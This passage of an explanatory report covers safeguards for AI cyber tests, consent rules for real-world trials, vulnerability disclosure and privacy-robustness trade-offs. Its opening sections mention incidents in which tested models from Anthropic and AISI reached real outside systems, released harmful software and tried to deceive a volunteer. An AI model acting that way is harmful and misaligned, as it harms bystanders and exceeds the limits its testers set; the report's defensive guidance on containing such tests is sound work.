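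2. Verify the isolation. Before each batch of runs, try to contact an outside machine that the tester owns. Check every shared service that the test machines can reach, and have the developer and the contractor both sign off on the same written description of the set-up.
3. Set stop conditions. Cut the connection automatically if the system contacts anything off the list, uses real login details or sends a message to a real person. Name someone who can stop the test at any hour, and someone else who must approve a restart.
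4. Keep logs. Record every action and network connection on a separate machine that the tested system can't change, and review the logs while the test runs.
5. Notify those affected. Before the test, decide who will contact them and how. Tell them what the system reached, when it did so and which login details they need to replace, even if the investigation isn't finished.

Written instructions can't replace the first two steps. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, so some of them mistook real systems for part of the exercise. The instructions should still state which systems the model may attack and forbid everything else. Anthropic thinks a clear limit might have prevented its incidents, and AISI had not told its models how they could use the internet.

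Isolation makes some tests less realistic. Irregular argues that internet access is sometimes essential because real attackers have it. A model may also recognise an address ending in ".test" and behave differently. AISI still allows internet access but now requires testers to justify it. Testers can run a test in isolation first and open a connection only if the results leave an important question unanswered.

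The third step needs automation because models act faster than people can respond. OpenAI now expects staff to pause a test if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. That is much better than nine days, but the harmful software in Anthropic's case was online for only about an hour. Pausing first and investigating afterwards is safer, since a false alarm only delays the test. Irregular points out that false alarms will be common, because a cybersecurity test is full of activity that looks like an attack.

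Testers should keep logs after a test ends, because Anthropic was able to find intrusions from months earlier by searching old records. But logs can cause harm if they contain stolen data, so testers should restrict access to them, remove outsiders' personal data once the people affected no longer need it as evidence, and set a date for deleting the rest.

Victims also need help with the cost of repairs. Hugging Face's staff worked around the clock to repair damage from a test they had never agreed to. Before testing, developers should agree to pay for such repairs, and their contracts with outside testers should state who pays if both are at fault. In October 2026, the UK government announced that it would develop procedures for incidents involving AI agents, including support for the people affected, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

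### Consent for tests in real conditions

Some tests need real people because a laboratory can't reproduce the decision. A bank might want to try a new credit model on actual applications, or an employer might want to try a ranking program on actual candidates. Articles 60 and 61 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set rules for testing such high-risk systems in real conditions before they go on the market.

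The developer must submit a plan to the national authority and get its approval. If the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, except where national law doesn't allow this. The test can last up to six months and be extended once for six more. Participants must freely consent before the test, after learning its purpose, its length and any inconvenience it may cause. They can leave at any time without giving a reason and ask the developer to delete their personal data. The developer must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

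Tests for law enforcement do not need consent where asking for it would make the test impossible. Such a test must not harm the people involved, and the tester must delete their data afterwards.

Getting consent and reversing bad decisions only partly protect people. A job applicant may agree to a test because refusing might look uncooperative, so the employer should offer the ordinary process on equal terms and keep the recruiter from learning who refused. A bank can reopen a refused loan application, but an employer can't easily reverse a rejection once somebody else has the job. Where possible, the tester should first run the new system alongside the old one and use only the old one's output. The tester can then see how often the two outputs differ before the new system affects anyone, though data protection law still applies.

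These consent rules protect people who take part in a test. They would not have helped the volunteer whom AISI's model tried to deceive, because nobody knew in advance that the test would involve that person. Participants in an experiment on explanations can agree beforehand that some of the advice may be wrong. Because bystanders can't agree beforehand, the tester's only fair option is to keep the test away from them.

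### Publishing a weakness or waiting for a fix

A tester who finds a serious weakness has to decide whom to tell. Publishing it immediately lets users protect themselves and puts pressure on the developer to fix it, but also shows attackers how to exploit it. Keeping it secret from the public gives the developer time to fix the problem, but also makes it easier for the developer to ignore it.

Suppose attackers already exploit a weakness 50 times a month. Publishing it would raise this to 500 times a month but force the developer to fix it within one month. If the developer would otherwise take three months, secrecy leads to 150 attacks and publication to 500. Secrecy does more harm only if the developer would take more than ten months. The tester can't know in advance how long the developer would take, so security researchers usually tell the developer first and set a publication date, often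 90 days later.

The publication date should depend on the weakness. If attackers are already using it widely, they learn little from publication, and users need the warning sooner. Waiting also helps less with a model that people have downloaded, because the developer can't repair their copies. If the same attack works on several companies' models, the tester should tell all the companies before publishing.

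Testers can often warn people about a weakness without publishing the attack. They can say which systems are at risk, how serious the weakness is and what users should do, and give the working details only to the developer and to researchers who need to check the result. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations that its models had entered, but planned to give METR, an independent testing organisation, access to all of them. This is a reasonable compromise, since outsiders would otherwise have to rely on Anthropic's own account.

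Protecting victims is a weaker reason for withholding the number of incidents. Irregular did not say how many had occurred, and security experts criticised it for leaving key questions unanswered, as The Record reported in *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*. The number would not help an attacker, and without it other developers can't judge how common the problem is.

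Independent testers may also stay silent to protect themselves. Many companies forbid attacks on their models in their terms of service, and can close a tester's account or sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that companies promise legal protection to people who test in good faith. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* examined seven leading developers and found that none fully protected outside researchers. A company's promise can't protect anyone from criminal prosecution, so a tester looking for illegal images would still need authorisation from the state.

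## Choosing between systems when test results conflict

A team that tests several versions of a system often finds that none is best on every test, partly because fixing one weakness can create another. For example, adversarial training makes a model harder to fool, but can also make it easier to work out whose data the model was trained on, and can change the heatmaps that users see.

### How adversarial training affects privacy

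In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) tried membership inference on models trained with six defences. All six made the models leak more about which examples were in their training data. The table shows results for the small photographs in CIFAR-10. Half of the photographs in the membership test came from the training data, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

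| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, new images | Robust accuracy, training images | Membership attack's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0% | 0% | 57.4% |
| Standard adversarial training | 87.3% | 46.6% | 96.1% | 75.7% |
| TRADES | 88.0% | 46.5% | 76.1% | 67.1% |

Adversarial training teaches a model to keep its answers steady when a training image is slightly altered, but that steadiness only partly carries over to new images. An attacker can therefore alter a photograph slightly and see whether the model stays confident. If it does, the photograph was probably in the training data. Training against larger alterations made this leak worse, raising the attack's accuracy from 66.5% with a perturbation budget of 2/255 to 75.7% with 8/255.

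The two adversarially trained models in the table are almost equally robust, but the one trained with TRADES leaks much less. Similar levels of robustness can therefore come with different losses of privacy. A developer who had tried only the standard method would have overestimated the privacy loss that robustness requires.

In another kind of leak, an attacker with full access to a face recognition model tries to reconstruct the faces of people in its training data. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, published in July 2026, examined three privacy defences. Each one-point drop in successful reconstructions came with a 0.31 to 5.4 point drop in robust accuracy, depending on the size of the adversarial changes. The researchers think this happens because robust models rely on features that people can see, which are also what an attacker needs to draw a recognisable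 face. To test this, they trained models to rely more on patterns people can't see. Successful reconstructions fell from 84% to 6.5%, but the models became easier to fool.

Four other defences seemed to avoid this conflict. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, tested whether they did by changing the goal that the attack optimises and making its initial steps ten times larger. The attack's success rate rose from 10.5% to 69.2% against one of the four, NegLS, and from 40.1% to 87.3% against another, Trap-MID. The 87.3% is higher than the standard attack achieved on a model with no defence. Much of the apparent privacy was due to testing with a weak attack, as was much of the apparent robustness in older tests of adversarial defences.

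The results also depend on how the tester decides whether a reconstruction looks like the right person. Researchers usually use a second classifier for this. The standard choice recognised 82% of the faces reconstructed from an undefended model and 43% of those from an adversarially trained model. When Smith and colleagues used an adversarially trained classifier instead, it recognised 46% of the faces from the undefended model and 90% of those from the adversarially trained one. Changing the second classifier therefore reversed which model looked more private. Either classifier could be wrong, so a team choosing between such models should also ask people to compare a sample of the faces.

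Researchers don't yet know whether any practical defence can prevent reconstruction without making a model less robust. These experiments used image classifiers and gave the attacker unusually good access, so they provide little evidence about a credit model that attackers can only query.

### Clearer heatmaps

Adversarial training can also make heatmaps look better. Smith and colleagues plotted which pixels most affected the models' outputs during their attacks. The plots for the adversarially trained models traced the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face.

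A clearer map may not be more faithful, and the improvement may be limited to images. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* cites research in which adversarial training made explanations less faithful for other kinds of data. After retraining a model, a team should therefore repeat its deletion tests and check whether the clearer maps make users more likely to accept wrong advice.

### Which conflicts are unavoidable

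*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* considers five aims: fairness, privacy, robustness, explanation and measuring uncertainty. For each of the ten pairs, it gives examples of how improving either aim can harm the other. For instance, making a model fairer can lead it to memorise more about people in small groups, which exposes them to membership inference. Conversely, differentially private training limits the influence of unusual records, which can make the model less accurate for small groups.

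The paper concludes that such conflicts are pervasive, but its evidence better supports the claim that they are possible, because it deliberately focused on harmful interactions and left out helpful ones. A team can't use it to estimate how likely or how large a conflict would be in its own system, but it is a useful list of things to retest.

Some conflicts are mathematically unavoidable. Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022), in *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI*, describe a proof that three common kinds of fairness can't all hold in one model unless it is perfect or trivial. To see why two of them conflict, suppose a fraud detector catches 80% of fraud and wrongly flags 20% of honest applications in each of two groups. If half of the first group's applications are fraudulent, 80% of its flags are correct. If a fifth of the second group's are fraudulent, only 50% of its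 flags are correct. The error rates are equal, but honest people make up a much larger share of those flagged in the second group. Making the flags equally reliable would require unequal error rates.

Datta and colleagues also cite proofs that a differentially private model can't guarantee exact equality between groups on several common measures and still be useful. The proofs don't rule out a useful private model with small gaps between groups.

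The evidence for a conflict between robustness and privacy is weaker. Researchers have observed the conflict in many image models, but that doesn't prove that every robust model must leak information about its training data. Better methods have reduced some of the observed conflicts. For example, extra synthetic data raised both ordinary and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) found in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that training methods that limit overfitting greatly weakened a leading membership attack. Starting from a model already trained on other data weakened it further and improved accuracy. A developer who combines these methods with adversarial training would still need to test the result.

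### Three versions of a face-matching program

Suppose a government agency pays benefits through online accounts. To log in, people take a photograph of themselves, and a program compares it with the one on file. Thieves use digitally altered photographs to try to get into other people's accounts. When the program rejects someone, staff can look at a heatmap of its decision. The developer offers three versions of the program, trained on photographs of past claimants. Group 1 makes up 80% of users and group 2 the other 20%.

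| Test result (invented) | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 92% | 86% | 84% |
| Robust accuracy, group 1 | 20% | 62% | 57% |
| Robust accuracy, group 2 | 15% | 45% | 52% |
| Robust accuracy, all users | 19% | 58.6% | 56% |
| Membership attack's true-positive rate | 2% | 5% | 2% |
| Heatmaps that pass a deletion test | 80% | 80% | 65% |

The membership attack has a false-positive rate of 1%, so guessing would also find 1% of the people in the training data.

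The agency can immediately discard any version that another one equals or beats on every test, but this doesn't rule out any of these three. It should also check that the test included enough people from group 2. With only 200, C's seven-point lead over B could be due to chance.

#### Minimum standards

An agency can set a minimum score for each test and reject any version that falls short on any of them. The choice then depends on where the agency sets the minimums.

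| Accuracy at least | Robust accuracy in each group at least | Membership rate at most | Heatmaps passing at least | Versions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 3% | 70% | A |
| 85% | 40% | 5% | 70% | B |
| 80% | 50% | 3% | 60% | C |
| 85% | 50% | 3% | 70% | None |

Minimum standards prevent a good result on one test from hiding an unacceptable result on another. But a version that misses a minimum by a tenth of a point fails just like one that misses by 40 points, and exceeding a minimum earns no credit. If no version passes, the agency should keep its existing checks while the developer works on a better version, rather than lower a standard until one passes, which would defeat the standard's purpose.

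#### Weighted scores

The agency could instead combine the results into a single score. Suppose it gives ordinary accuracy and overall robust accuracy a weight of 40% each, and privacy and heatmaps 10% each. If the privacy score is 100 minus the membership rate, B ranks first with 75.3, followed by C with 72.3 and A with 62.2.

That privacy score is 98 for A and C and 95 for B, so it hardly separates the versions. Yet the attack on B finds five times as many people as guessing would, compared with twice as many for A and C. The agency could reasonably use a scale on which a rate of 1% scores 100 and a rate of 5% scores zero. A would then get 59.9, B 65.8 and C 70.0, so C would win even though the weights haven't changed.

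Changing the weights can also make A win. On the original scale, this happens if ordinary accuracy counts for 80%, robust accuracy for 10%, and privacy and heatmaps for 5% each. A weighted score is useful for choosing between acceptable versions with small differences, but the agency should publish both the scales and the weights, and check whether reasonable changes to either would change the winner.

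#### Priority to the worst-off group

A third rule is to choose the version that is best for whichever group does worst. Group 2 has the lowest robust accuracy with every version, and that accuracy is highest with C.

But people in group 2 also log in when nobody is attacking them. Suppose there are 10,000 attempts to log in to their accounts, and 100 of these are attacks by thieves. For simplicity, assume that ordinary accuracy is the same for both groups, that every ordinary mistake locks out an honest user, and that every mistake under attack lets a thief in.

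| Group 2, per 10,000 attempts | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest users locked out | 792 | 1,386 | 1,584 |
| Thieves let in | 85 | 55 | 48 |

C stops seven more thefts than B but locks out 198 more honest users. C is therefore better for group 2 only if a theft does more than about 28 times as much harm as a lockout. A is best if a theft does less than about 20 times as much harm, and B is best between 20 and 28. C is easy to justify if a locked-out user only has to take another photograph while a theft leaves someone without rent money for weeks, but it may not be if a lockout means travelling to an office.

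Group 1 does worse with C than with B on both measures. In the same period, group 1 would have 40,000 attempts, 400 of them attacks, and C would let in 20 more thieves than B. Across both groups, C therefore results in 13 more thefts. Someone who wants to minimise total harm would count that against C, but someone who thinks it unfair for one group to be much easier to rob would accept some extra thefts to narrow the gap, and no further test can settle that disagreement.

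The rule also leaves out former users. If the training data covers 20,000 past claimants, the membership attack finds about 1,000 of them in B and 400 in C. Someone exposed as a past claimant could lose a job or a tenancy, and past claimants get nothing from better security today.

Combining the rules is a sensible approach. The agency could first set limits on harms that nobody should have to accept, then choose from the versions that pass the one that is best for the worst-off group, and use a weighted score only to decide between versions with close results. With a maximum membership rate of 3% and a minimum robust accuracy of 40% in each group, only C would remain. Its weaker heatmaps would still be a problem, but the agency could stop showing them and let staff compare the two photographs directly.

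### Who sets the standards, and when

The agency should set its standards before it sees the results. Any of the first three rows in the table of minimums could sound reasonable, so a manager who already wanted B could propose the second row and present the choice as neutral. Deciding early also tells the developer what to aim for. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* recommends ranking the aims before development starts, with help from developers, users and the people the system makes decisions about. It then recommends estimating how likely and how serious each conflict is, and retesting every aim after each change.

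Developers know what is technically possible, but they shouldn't set the standards alone, because they gain from a sale and don't suffer the harm from a theft or a leak. In this example, the agency's leaders should make the final decision, since the public can hold them responsible for it. The leaders should hear from users in both groups, staff who deal with lockouts, and past claimants.

Affected people can supply facts that the tests don't measure, such as how long a stolen payment takes to replace or how many users can't easily travel to an office. Those facts determine whether a theft is 10 or 100 times as bad as a lockout. A technical choice can also harm a small community. Datta and colleagues cite research on the 2020 US census which found that differential privacy reduced the population figures for Native American reservations with fewer than 5,000 people by an average of 34%. Funding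 for roads and schools depends on such figures, so an error that barely changes a national average could matter a great deal locally.

It is more useful to describe outcomes, such as "seven fewer thefts and 198 more lockouts", and ask people which they would prefer and why than to ask them to choose between metrics. Datta and colleagues report that people without technical training often misunderstand fairness measures and don't agree with all of them. In one study they cite, people who understood demographic parity better tended to like it less.

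A panel can't decide everything, because ten volunteers can't represent every user, and current users shouldn't be able to give up past claimants' privacy for their own security. If the agency overrules a panel, it should publish its reasons.

The record of the decision should let an outsider reconstruct it. It should include:

- the standards, the date the agency set them, who took part and who disagreed
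- every version tested, including the rejected ones
- the results for each group, with margins of error and the settings of each attack
- any later change to a standard, and the reason for it
- the harms the agency accepted, who is likely to bear them, and what it will do to reduce them
- the events that will trigger a new decision, such as a stronger attack or a retrained model

The agency may need to keep some attack settings confidential, but it can still publish the results and its reasons.

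### When "trade-off" excuses poor engineering

A developer can call a weakness a trade-off when it is the result of poor work. Version B might leak because it memorised its training photographs, and the developer might not have tried using TRADES or stopping training earlier. The agency would then be choosing between people's privacy and their security when it could have had more of both.

The results for TRADES and for methods that limit overfitting make this a serious objection. Datta and colleagues add that researchers also dispute the common assumption that models simple enough to understand must be less accurate. Before accepting that a trade-off exists, the agency should ask the developer which alternatives it tried, whether it tuned each one properly, and whether any published system does better on both measures. A developer that has tested only one defence with one set of settings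 has shown only that this version has a weakness.

But better engineering can't remove a conflict that mathematicians have proved unavoidable. If thieves are already robbing accounts protected by A, waiting a year for a version without drawbacks could do more harm than switching to C now. Claims to have removed a trade-off also need strong tests. NegLS seemed to have removed one until researchers improved the attack. A fair compromise is to give the developer a fixed period to improve the weakest result, use the best acceptable version in the meantime, and test the new version with attacks that are at least as strong.

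### What authorities require

Official rules and guidance leave most of these choices to the organisations involved. In its 2025 report *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns that systems optimised only for accuracy tend to be less robust and less fair, and that optimising for robustness can reduce accuracy and fairness. NIST expects that most organisations will have to accept trade-offs and set priorities according to how they use the system. The report's guidance is not binding.

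The EU AI Act is binding, but it doesn't set minimum scores either, so an agency couldn't use it to determine whether 45% robust accuracy is enough. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. The instructions must state the accuracy and robustness found in testing and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against adversarial examples where appropriate.

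Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details, but they are late, which is one reason the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The table shows the timetable as of December 2026.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 13 and 15, for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
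| Articles 13 and 15, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The chatbot duty applies whatever the system's level of risk, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). It requires only that people know they are dealing with an AI system, not that they know why the system gave a particular answer.

Most high-risk systems already in use when the later duties begin will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. High-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption could discourage companies from replacing a weak old model with a more robust design, because the new design would have to meet all the requirements.

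Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, except for systems used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the decision's main elements. According to an online guide, *EU AI Act Article 86*, this right covers decisions in which a person also took part, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only fully automated ones.

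It isn't clear whether people can use this right yet. Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, but the July 2026 regulation postponed until December 2027 the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk. A company could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk before then. An organisation that already bases decisions on such a system would be wise to prepare explanations now, especially since the GDPR may require them anyway.

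In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the EU Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR entitled a customer to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A mobile phone company had refused the customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court said a complicated formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell the customer how the result would have changed if their personal data had been different, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

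The words "actually applied" also make faithfulness important. A company that chose a model like C for its privacy or fairness, but explained the model's decisions with unfaithful heatmaps, could fail to meet this standard however clear the heatmaps looked. It would need another way to explain those decisions, such as counterfactuals checked by rerunning the model.

The credit assessment company had argued that a fuller explanation would reveal trade secrets. The court held that a company making this argument must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law can't put trade secrets first in every case. Developers should therefore keep enough detail about each version of a model for an authority to check an explanation against it, even if the customer never sees that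 detail.
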